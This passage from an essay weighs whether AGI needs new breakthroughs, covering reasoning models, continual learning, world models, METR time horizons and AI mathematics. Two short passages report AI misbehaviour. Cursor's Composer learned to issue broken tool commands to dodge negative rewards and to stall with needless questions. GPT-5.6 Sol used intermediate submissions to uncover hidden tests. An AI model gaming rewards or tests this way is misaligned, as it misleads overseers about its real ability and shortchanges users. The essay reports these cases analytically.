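OpenAI's steep improvement in pretraining in 2026 suggests that scaling up pretraining could still deliver more than Sutskever implied in his interview. But OpenAI attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research together with investment in computing power, so it is also evidence that research mattered. Scaling and research were never really alternatives. Genewein and colleagues note that algorithms kept improving throughout the scaling years, largely through many small changes that add up. That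 kind of research belongs with ordinary engineering, whereas Sutskever was talking about finding a new principle of learning.

The Epoch Capabilities Index cannot show whether Sutskever is right about that, because it measures how well models perform, not how much training they needed. Language models still train on thousands of times more words than a child hears. Another year of rising scores does not refute Sutskever either, because he expected existing methods to keep improving for a while.

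### Reasoning models as a test case

In 2022, "scaling" meant increasing the number of parameters and the amount of training data, the N and D of the Chinchilla formula. Developers now also scale reinforcement learning, by giving a model more tasks and more attempts at them, and let the model use more computing power while answering. OpenAI's o3, for example, did better on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it used far more computing power.

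These newer kinds of scaling can matter more than the original kind. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on training a smaller model further after pretraining. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher on the index. Epoch AI adds that this later training is hard to expand quickly because it requires a lot of experimentation and high-quality tasks that take time to design, so buying more chips is not enough.

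The reasoning models of 2024 are the best test of whether scaling was enough, because both sides cite them as evidence. Critics say these models needed a new method. The Chinchilla formula has no term for rewards or for time spent on an answer, and no choice of model size (N) and amount of training data (D) would have produced o1. In a rough comparison of OpenAI's own models, pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the index rose from 126 to 153. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a much larger model without reasoning training, scored 5 points lower than o1, which had come out two months earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning in written steps greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss.

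Supporters of scaling reply that pretraining made the method possible. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was already good at using written steps of reasoning, which led the company to train the skill directly. Reinforcement learning can only reward a good chain of reasoning if the model sometimes produces one. Supporters see reasoning as another thing to scale, because companies then improved the method by applying more of it, and the index rose at a steady rate.

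Some of the acceleration on the index probably came from improvements other than reasoning. Spending and data were also growing, and Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the acceleration to about April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

Critics can fairly claim that the 2022 recipe was not enough on its own. They can also object to counting every later invention as scaling, because almost any useful method works better with more computing power, and on that definition no breakthrough could count against the view that scaling is enough. Supporters can fairly claim that the missing method was an extra stage of training for the same kind of network, that it depended on what pretraining had already achieved, and that pretraining began to improve again in 2026. Khoja and Hiscott class reasoning models as a breakthrough and not a paradigm shift, and these points support them. Anyone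 who said in 2022 that only engineering remained was wrong, but the missing idea arrived within about two years, from one of the companies that had done most to promote scaling.

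## Learning and remembering after training

Reasoning models changed how developers train language models, but a model's weights still normally stay fixed after release. The model therefore loses what it learns in one job unless it or its harness writes the lesson down. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares this to working with a brilliant, highly educated recruit who is always on their first day. Such a recruit might discover on Monday that a client sends invoices in the wrong currency, then have to discover it again on Tuesday.

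Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means continuing to learn from experience and retaining what is learned, without losing old skills. Its absence is probably the obstacle to AGI they name most often. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still listed it as unsolved in April 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

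A written note would solve the invoice problem, but it would be much less help to a recruit who had to become a good negotiator, because people learn negotiation mostly by practice and cannot write most of it down. Much of the disagreement about continual learning is over how much work requires skills of this kind.

### How new training overwrites old skills

When developers keep training a model after its release, the new training tends to damage what the model already knows, often suddenly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that modern language models still have the problem.

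Suppose a shop decides on refunds with a network that has only two weights:

$$\text{score}=w_s\,s+w_f\,f$$

Here s is 1 if the customer bought the item in a sale, and f is 1 if the item is faulty. Each is 0 otherwise. The shop pays a refund if the score is positive. The shop first trains the network on faulty sale items, with a target score of 1. Both inputs are 1 in these examples, so training raises both weights equally, to 0.5.

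The shop then decides to refuse refunds on sale items that work. It trains the network only on examples of such items, with a target of −1. The fault input is 0 in every new example, so training changes only the sale weight, which falls to −1. The network now refuses refunds on faulty sale items too, although the shop never changed its rule for those.

| Training | Sale weight | Fault weight | Score for a faulty sale item | Score for a working sale item |
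|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old rule only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 (refund) | 0.5 (refund) |
| Old rule, then new rule | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 (refuse) | −1 (refuse) |
| Both rules together | −1 | 2 | 1 (refund) | −1 (refuse) |

The last row shows that the network could represent both rules at once. Training on the new examples alone could not find the weights that do this, because nothing in those examples would raise the fault weight.

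IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the research on forgetting into three strategies, all of which work to some extent on the refund network. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, which produces the last row of the table. Regularization limits changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, as in DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation of 2017. If regularization stopped the sale weight halfway, at −0.25, the network would make both decisions correctly, but narrowly, with scores of 0.25 and −0.25. The third strategy adds capacity. For example, a new unit that responds only to working sale items, with a weight of −1.5, would lower their score from 0.5 to −1 without affecting faulty items.

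These repairs are easy here because we can see what each weight does. In a language model with hundreds of billions of weights, developers cannot list every skill an update might damage, let alone find the weights responsible. Transformer also mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

### Where a system can keep what it learns

Developers have six main ways around the problem, and they differ in where the new knowledge goes.

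| Remedy | What the system stores, and where | How the model uses it later | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context window | The full record of the work, in the input | The model attends to the record as it writes | Costs rise with length, and the model can miss details |
| Notes and retrieval | Summaries and documents, in files outside the model | The harness finds relevant passages and adds them to the input | Notes go out of date, omit things or fail to turn up |
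| Periodic retraining | New knowledge, in the main weights | It can affect any answer, with no search | It is slow and expensive, and can cause forgetting |
| Small trainable add-ons | An adjustment, in a few extra weights | The software loads the add-on together with the model | There is too little room for a large new skill |
| Weight updates during use | Lessons from users' reactions, in the main weights | They can affect any answer, with no search | It needs a lot of feedback, and the model may learn the wrong lesson |
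| Architectures with memory | A compressed record, in a part of the network that keeps changing | The network consults that part as it runs | Space is limited, and new material can still interfere with old |

### Notes that the system rewrites

The history of ChatGPT's memory shows how notes fail and how far developers have fixed those failures. The April 2024 version saved a fact mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore. It lost anything it had not saved, and its notes went out of date. For example, a user who had returned home might ask for a takeaway and still get suggestions for Singapore.

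In 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reads past conversations and updates the notes without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a much stronger version, introduced in June 2026, which can change a note that a user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went.

OpenAI tested each version with prompts that the model could answer well only by recalling something about the user. The success rate rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The newest system still failed on about one prompt in six, which would be unacceptable in a human assistant. On prompts where the passage of time changed the right answer, it scored 75.1%. The tests also measure only whether ChatGPT remembers its users, which is easier than getting better at a job.

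Anthropic released a similar process for AI agents as a research preview in May 2026. It runs on a schedule, reviews the records of past sessions for recurring mistakes and useful methods, and edits the agents' shared notes. Developers can check the changes before they take effect. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasts this with compaction, which covers only a single conversation. Dreaming can spread what one agent learns to all the others, faster than a human recruit could teach colleagues.

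Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a company that makes AI for legal work. The agents' notes included workarounds for problems with particular file types and tools. A completion rate cannot exceed 100%, so Harvey's must have started below about 17%. The agents had therefore been failing at most of these tasks, and we should not expect such a gain where they already do well. The result does suggest that agents stop making some beginner's mistakes once they can read what went wrong before.

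### Training on what users do

The standard way to put new knowledge into the weights is to retrain the model with old material mixed in, which is replay on a very large scale. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

$$W'=W+BA$$

W is one of the model's grids of weights. If it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B and A produces a grid the same size as W, but together they contain only 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly. Because the add-on is so small, it can change W in only a few independent ways. Transformer compares add-ons to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can adjust the recipes but would hardly turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

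Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, goes further and retrains its models on what users do. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the company trains it by reinforcement learning on which suggestions people accept or reject. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned when not to suggest an edit.

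In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, based on signals such as whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied message. It then adjusts all the model's weights and can produce a new version every five hours. According to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor tests each version for lost abilities before releasing it.

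The gains were modest. As daily.dev reports, Composer's edits were kept 2.28% more often, messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. Composer also learned to issue broken commands to its tools, which let it avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

Deployed language models are no longer all frozen, since Cursor's keep learning after release. But they learn very differently from a recruit, who may need only one correction, whereas Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the AI researcher Khurram Javed objects that pooled training also leaves out what an individual user wants to teach. Javed would like to teach a personal copy of the model something specific, without competing with 100,000 other people.

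A model that learned separately from each user would create problems of its own. Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out that people trust current models partly because a model that worked yesterday should work today. Transformer notes that malicious users could also teach a model to be racist. Developers would have to keep testing the model as it changed.

### Networks with a memory of their own

The human brain seems to avoid catastrophic forgetting by storing new memories quickly and fairly separately in the hippocampus, while the neocortex changes slowly. Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, has a similar division. The weights of a small memory module change during use when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Unlike a long context window, the module does not have to keep every word.

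In November 2025 Google extended the idea in a framework called Nested Learning, in which different parts of a network update at different speeds. The fastest parts handle the immediate input, slower parts keep more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. A prototype called Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and beat some rival designs at finding a fact hidden in a long document. The second test measures recall, so it does not show that Hope can learn a trade over several months. Goodhart concluded that the results do not solve forgetting, but suggest that spreading updates over several timescales reduces it.

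Researchers are trying similar methods on robots, which may have to work in different lighting or handle a lighter object than they did in practice. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a system that predicts what will happen around a robot and adjusts during planning when its predictions are wrong.

### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks it was a mistake to build AI systems that stop learning. He thinks an intelligent system has a goal, acts, sees what happens and adjusts. A language model instead learns from what people wrote. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said such a model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. It may write that a glass will break, but if the glass bounces, the model's weights don't change.

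Sutton and Javed add the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any mind or machine. Everything a system knows is therefore a rough approximation, and the system has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in, however much it was trained before release. Javed gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years some learn to do so by watching their feet. Their brains replace a way of walking that had worked for decades, which is a much deeper change than adding a fact.

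Patel asked why this kind of learning could not start from a language model. Sutton replied that it could in principle, but that AI researchers who started with human knowledge in the past became attached to it, and their methods lost to ones that learned for themselves. This history is a reason for caution, but it cannot show that language models are a dead end.

Patel also pointed out that reinforcement learning already gives language models goals, such as solving a mathematics problem. Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case, because a system can calculate the consequences of its moves, whereas in the physical world it has to discover them. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against part of this, because Astra had to work out the rules by trying moves. But what it learned was held in its input, and its weights did not change. Sutton's claim that language models lack lasting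 learning is well supported, but the case that they are the wrong foundation for it is much weaker, and Cursor's experience is some evidence against it.

Sutton and Javed have long experience, but they also have a stake in the argument because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continually.

### Whether notes and long contexts could be enough

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers and rejects the argument that a model could learn a job without new weights. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become productive. According to the argument, a model that could keep six months of work in its context window might learn the job there.

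The amount of text is within reason. Someone who reads and hears 30,000 words a day takes in 3.75 million words over 125 working days, or nearly 5 million tokens at 1.3 tokens per word. That is about five times the context window of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Images and video would add much more.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning without a special solution. Zvi Mowshowitz argues, more cautiously, that language models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. Both could cite how organisations already work. A hospital does not rely on nurses to remember every patient, and a law firm keeps files so another lawyer can take over a case.

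Patel's main objection is that the record keeps growing. A standard transformer stores intermediate results for every token in the input and uses them to generate each new token, so a longer record needs more memory and computation. People compress what they learn, and Patel thinks this compression helps them apply it to new cases. A doctor who has seen a thousand rashes does not compare the next one with each of them. Amodei also told Patel that performance may fall when a model uses a longer context than it was trained on.

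Patel adds that keeping lessons out of the weights wastes the experience that models gain in real jobs. Labs already use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve users. The waste matters most in work that developers cannot simulate, such as building a business or winning an election, because nobody can run the same election a thousand times to find out which decision helped.

Notes and long contexts therefore seem to be enough for much office work, where the procedures are written down or could be. But they are a poor substitute for practice when a skill depends on judgments that nobody can put into words.

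### A breakthrough or ordinary engineering

Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close every gap on their list except learning and remembering after training. They think this gap needs a breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift, and they say its timing and solution are the most uncertain. They suggest the solution may involve lasting changes to the model's weights.

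People at Anthropic have been more optimistic. In August 2025 Amodei said the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas later predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Whether he was right depends on what counts as satisfying. The memory products that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 rewrite notes, not the model's weights. Cursor changes the weights, but with feedback pooled from many users. None of these announcements describes a general model that learns a new skill from one user's work and keeps it in its weights.

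Sutton and Javed think the remedy requires a more fundamental change than Khoja and Hiscott expect. Javed calls the problem "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Their proposal gives every weight its own rate of change, which the system also learns, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. It also uses continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random weights during training. Sutton and colleagues published that method in *Nature*.

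The refund network shows why they want both methods. Slowing down the old weights would protect the old rule but would also stop the network from learning the new one, so it needs a new unit to learn the new rule. Javed doubts that developers could add these methods to an existing model, because a network has to learn how to learn from the start of its training. They would have to train a new foundation model from scratch. If he is right, and if continual learning ends the division between training and use, it would come close to a paradigm shift. Yet Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and hopes to have much better methods within a couple of years.

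Remembering facts, preferences and procedures is an engineering problem, because the method exists and its error rate is falling. Updating a model from millions of quick reactions, as Cursor does, is also an engineering problem. Learning a substantial new skill from one stream of experience, without losing old ones, still needs a breakthrough, and Khoja and Hiscott's classification is right on this point. The case for a paradigm shift rests mostly on Javed's view that existing models cannot be converted to learn this way. A single large pretrained model that did so would refute that view.

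## World models, planning and errors over long tasks

Yann LeCun also wants to start over with a different kind of model. He thinks that predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world behaves, and that a language model's mistakes accumulate as a task gets longer. Developers could solve either problem without solving the other. A program that prepares tax returns has to stay reliable for hours but doesn't need to predict how objects move. A robot that can catch a ball may still make too many mistakes to finish a long task.

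### Predicting states instead of pixels

A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Someone who tips a jug knows roughly where the water will go without working out the path of every drop. LeCun objects that generative models have to predict such details too. In slides from April 2026, he wrote that token-based versions "simply do not work" with high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data such as video. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a video has too many possible next frames to list.

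LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has an encoder, E, which turns images into lists of numbers that describe the state of a scene, and a predictor, P, which works only on those lists. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\left\lVert P\big(E(x),a\big)-E(y)\right\rVert^2$$

In the formula, x is the camera's current view, a is an action and y is the view afterwards, so the formula measures the gap between the predicted state and the real one. For video with no record of actions, developers leave out a and hide parts of the video for the system to predict. Suppose a cup slides along a table in front of a tree. Training pushes the encoder to record the cup's position but not the movement of each leaf, because including unpredictable details like these only adds to the error.

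The error would also be zero if the encoder turned every image into the same list of zeros, which would be useless. LeCun calls this "collapse" and describes two kinds of remedy. Distillation takes the target, E(y), from a second copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Information maximisation adds a penalty if the lists for different images carry too little information.

To plan, the software encodes a picture of the goal, predicts where many possible sequences of actions would lead, and picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal. For example, a robot might need to push a cup from the 10 cm mark on a shelf to the 40 cm mark. If the software predicts that a gentle push would move the cup to 30 cm and a harder one to 38 cm, it chooses the harder push. The robot makes the first movement in the sequence, takes a new picture and plans again, so if the cup slips, the next plan starts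 from the cup's actual position.

### What world models can do so far

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a JEPA from Meta, where LeCun then worked. The system trained on more than a million hours of internet video, then on 62 hours of robot video. It could then control robot arms to grasp and move objects in places where it had not trained. But people had to supply subgoals, such as a picture of the gripper holding a cup, so they did part of the planning.

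According to the survey *World Models* (2026), V-JEPA 2 identified 77.3% of the actions in a test of motion understanding. In a test with videos of people in kitchens, its five best guesses about the next action included the right one only 39.7% of the time. Success on the kitchen test depends partly on predicting people's intentions, since physics isn't enough to predict whether a cook will reach for the salt or the pepper.

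French Tech Journal reports that LeWorldModel, a JEPA from 2026, matched or beat systems with pretrained encoders on some simpler control tasks but did worse in visually complex 3D environments. Its prediction error jumped when an object teleported, which the journal takes as a sign that it had learned basic physical rules. The jump does show that the model had learned how objects normally move, but a system can detect an unusual event without being able to plan around it.

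LeCun overstates the case against generative models in his slides, since video generators such as Google DeepMind's Veo already produce convincing clips. The company's Genie also generates scenes that a user can move through. But a narrower version of his argument still holds, because a clip can look right even though a cup in it changes shape, and generating every pixel for hundreds of possible plans wastes computation when the aim is to choose one.

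Other developers use language models to control robots. Google DeepMind built RT-2, released in 2023, by taking a model trained on text and images from the web and training it to output a robot's movements as tokens. RT-2 can use what it learned about objects from the web data, but it outputs a movement directly instead of comparing the likely results of several.

Language models can also build a different kind of world model. When GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that it wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This is good evidence that a model that starts from text can predict and plan in a new environment. It is weaker evidence that such a model can predict how physical objects behave, because nobody can describe the movement of something like a wet towel in rules as neat as those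 of the games.

LeCun has a financial interest in this argument. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes as building world models for drones, robotaxis and other autonomous machines. IBM reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion and that World Labs, founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion. According to CNIL's *From language models to world models*, LeCun calls the project "the third revolution in AI", after deep learning and chatbots. Investors have shown confidence in the approach, but the robots in published research still do fairly simple tasks.

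Physical understanding is best classed as a problem that needs a breakthrough. Khoja and Hiscott were more optimistic, but they relied on the general trend in scores. The robot results show that the parts of a solution exist, but nobody has shown a system that sets its own subgoals and carries out a long physical job in an unfamiliar place. LeCun's view that this takes a paradigm shift is harder to support. *V-JEPA 2* reports that developers can connect its encoder to a language model, which then answers questions about video, so a JEPA may add to language models rather than replace them. The obstacle also matters less under definitions such as that of Morris and colleagues, which don't require AGI to have a body.

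### Errors that compound and errors that get fixed

LeCun's other argument, which he has made in lectures, concerns any model that produces its output one piece at a time. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is

$$P(\text{success})=(1-e)^n$$

If a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, and any error makes the task fail, it will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. On these assumptions, a model could do very well in a short conversation and still almost always fail at a week's work.

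Agents can correct some of their errors. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, read the error message and fix the line that caused it. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage. Its chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37% to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. For 1,000 steps the chance is only 37%, but catching 99 errors in 100 would raise it to 90%.

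The formula still holds for errors that nobody catches, and some are hard for a model to catch. A model that has misunderstood a request will probably check its work against the same misunderstanding. Other errors, such as a payment to the wrong account, cannot be undone. The best-known evidence on how often real systems leave errors unrepaired comes from measurements of how long a task they can complete.

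### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon does not measure how long the AI works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete.

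METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the AI six attempts at each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve of the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the human time, p is the probability that the AI succeeds, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

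*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows the horizon growing from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If unrepaired errors occurred at a constant rate within a task, this growth would mean that models now make them about 1,400 times less often per hour of human work. The error rate e in LeCun's formula has clearly changed, and the formula gives no reason to expect it to stay fixed.

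The newest figures are very uncertain because METR is running out of tasks that are too hard for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's tests included 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

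Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol but said the result depended heavily on how it treated suspicious runs. Sol sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The 11.3-hour estimate counts such runs as failures, and counting them as successes pushed it beyond the range METR trusts.

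The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

### From 50% success to 99%

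Few employers would accept an assistant who failed half of all assignments. Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that no data exist for 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

We can still estimate it from the points METR has measured. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted in a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (2025). For Mythos Preview, Marcus gives 16 hours at 50%, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours at 80%. The table extends METR's curve through each pair of points and compares it with LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant error rate.

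| Success required | GPT-5, METR's curve | GPT-5, constant error rate | Mythos Preview, METR's curve | Mythos Preview, constant error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min | 4 h | 5 h 9 min |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 29 seconds | 2 min | 10 min | 14 min |

On METR's curve, requiring 99% success makes the horizon about 100 times shorter for Mythos Preview and 280 times shorter for GPT-5. These estimates are rough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A smooth curve is therefore a poor guide in this range, which is where the 99% horizon falls.

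METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. The 99% horizon would have to double between six and seven times to grow from 10 minutes to 16 hours. If it follows the trend, that would take nearly four years at Cotra's estimate of the pace from 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year. At one doubling every four months, it would take just over two years.

LeCun's formula also mispredicts the pattern of failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures were random slips, GPT-5 would have only a 1 in 64 chance of succeeding on all six attempts at a task that it completes half the time. Most failures therefore came from particular tasks that the model couldn't do, where trying again would not have helped.

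### Tests closer to real work

METR's tasks are better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that software can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of differences from real work, including that the tasks involve no other agents and that very few heavily penalize mistakes. Agents can therefore recover from mistakes that would do more damage elsewhere, so the measured time horizons probably overstate the agents' ability to do real work.

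Using records from inside AI companies, Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, rather than the hours that benchmark trends suggest. Naam puts the gap at 41-fold for Google and 33-fold for OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR's human testers are new to each project, and someone who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three- or fourfold.

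OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows rapid improvement from this lower level. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of agents working alone on the company's research rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. But Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

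Scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, depend heavily on whether partial credit counts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, according to OpenAI, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. But Steel.dev lists Astra's score as partial credit on a subset of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when only fully completed tasks counted, in a run for which Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. Compounding errors could produce a gap of that size. An agent with a 78% chance of completing each of four independent parts of a task would complete all four 37% of the time.

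In programming, writing code that a project's maintainers would accept is a stricter standard than passing automatic tests. In August 2025, METR reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of a set of real software tasks, but that none of the 15 changes METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from Cognition, uses the stricter standard, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it. Mergeable code is no longer rare, though the tasks differ too much to treat these results as a rise from zero to 49%.

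Results on freelance work show a similar jump. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 real projects that clients commissioned from freelancers. El País Uruguay's *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* reports that Fable 5.2 met the required standard on 41.25% of them, nearly twice the 21.25% of Claude Opus 5.5. But Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

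### Jagged ability

Researchers call AI ability "jagged" because a model can have expert skill at some tasks and fail at elementary ones. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. People who can do the first can almost always do the second, so we are badly prepared for this combination. Ability is also uneven within a single job. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve the company's models.

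A time horizon averaged over many tasks hides differences between them. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so we can infer little from a model's 12-hour horizon in software about what it can do in event planning. Users need to know which tasks the model fails at, because a system that is right nine times in ten is much more useful if its failures are predictable.

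Some of the models' weakest results are in work that requires judgment. In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

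Long-task reliability is therefore an engineering problem wherever a system can find out that it has made a mistake. As developers have applied reinforcement learning on longer tasks, automatic tests and better harnesses, the length of tasks that systems can complete has kept growing. Reaching 99% reliability may take years of this work, but it doesn't require an unknown method. Judgment is harder to classify, because developers still lack good training data for work that takes months to assess. Training on checkable tasks may improve judgment too, as training in mathematics improved other kinds of reasoning in Huan and colleagues' study. If it doesn't, reliable judgment will require a breakthrough in how models learn from results that are disputed or slow to arrive.

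## New ideas, and the argument that AI will do the remaining research

If learning from slow or disputed results needs a breakthrough, a person or an AI will have to come up with it. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis proposed a demanding test of AI's inventiveness, which was whether a system could invent the board game Go, as well as play it at world-champion level, or arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew. He thought the systems of the time were still far from being that inventive. Ben Goertzel had made a similar point in May 2023, saying that machines as smart as people would need to take big leaps beyond their training and that AI could not yet do this.

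Hassabis's question could be about any of three abilities: solving a problem that people have posed, finding a method that nobody has used before, or coming up with a question or concept that nobody has considered. Inventing Go takes the third, because nobody had posed a problem to which Go was the answer. Developing relativity also took the third. By 1905 physicists already had many of the equations, but Einstein gave up the assumption that two events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for everyone.

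### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

The most famous result of the year is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the errors in these estimates to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on one straight line. If they do, the estimate for one million can be off by at most about 550, and a similar limit applies however far we count.

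On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found by working with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, the checker is a small program that applies fixed rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and confirmed it the next day.

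Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz said Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. But Alpöge said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece* (2026) reports that he has not yet mastered all the mathematical details.

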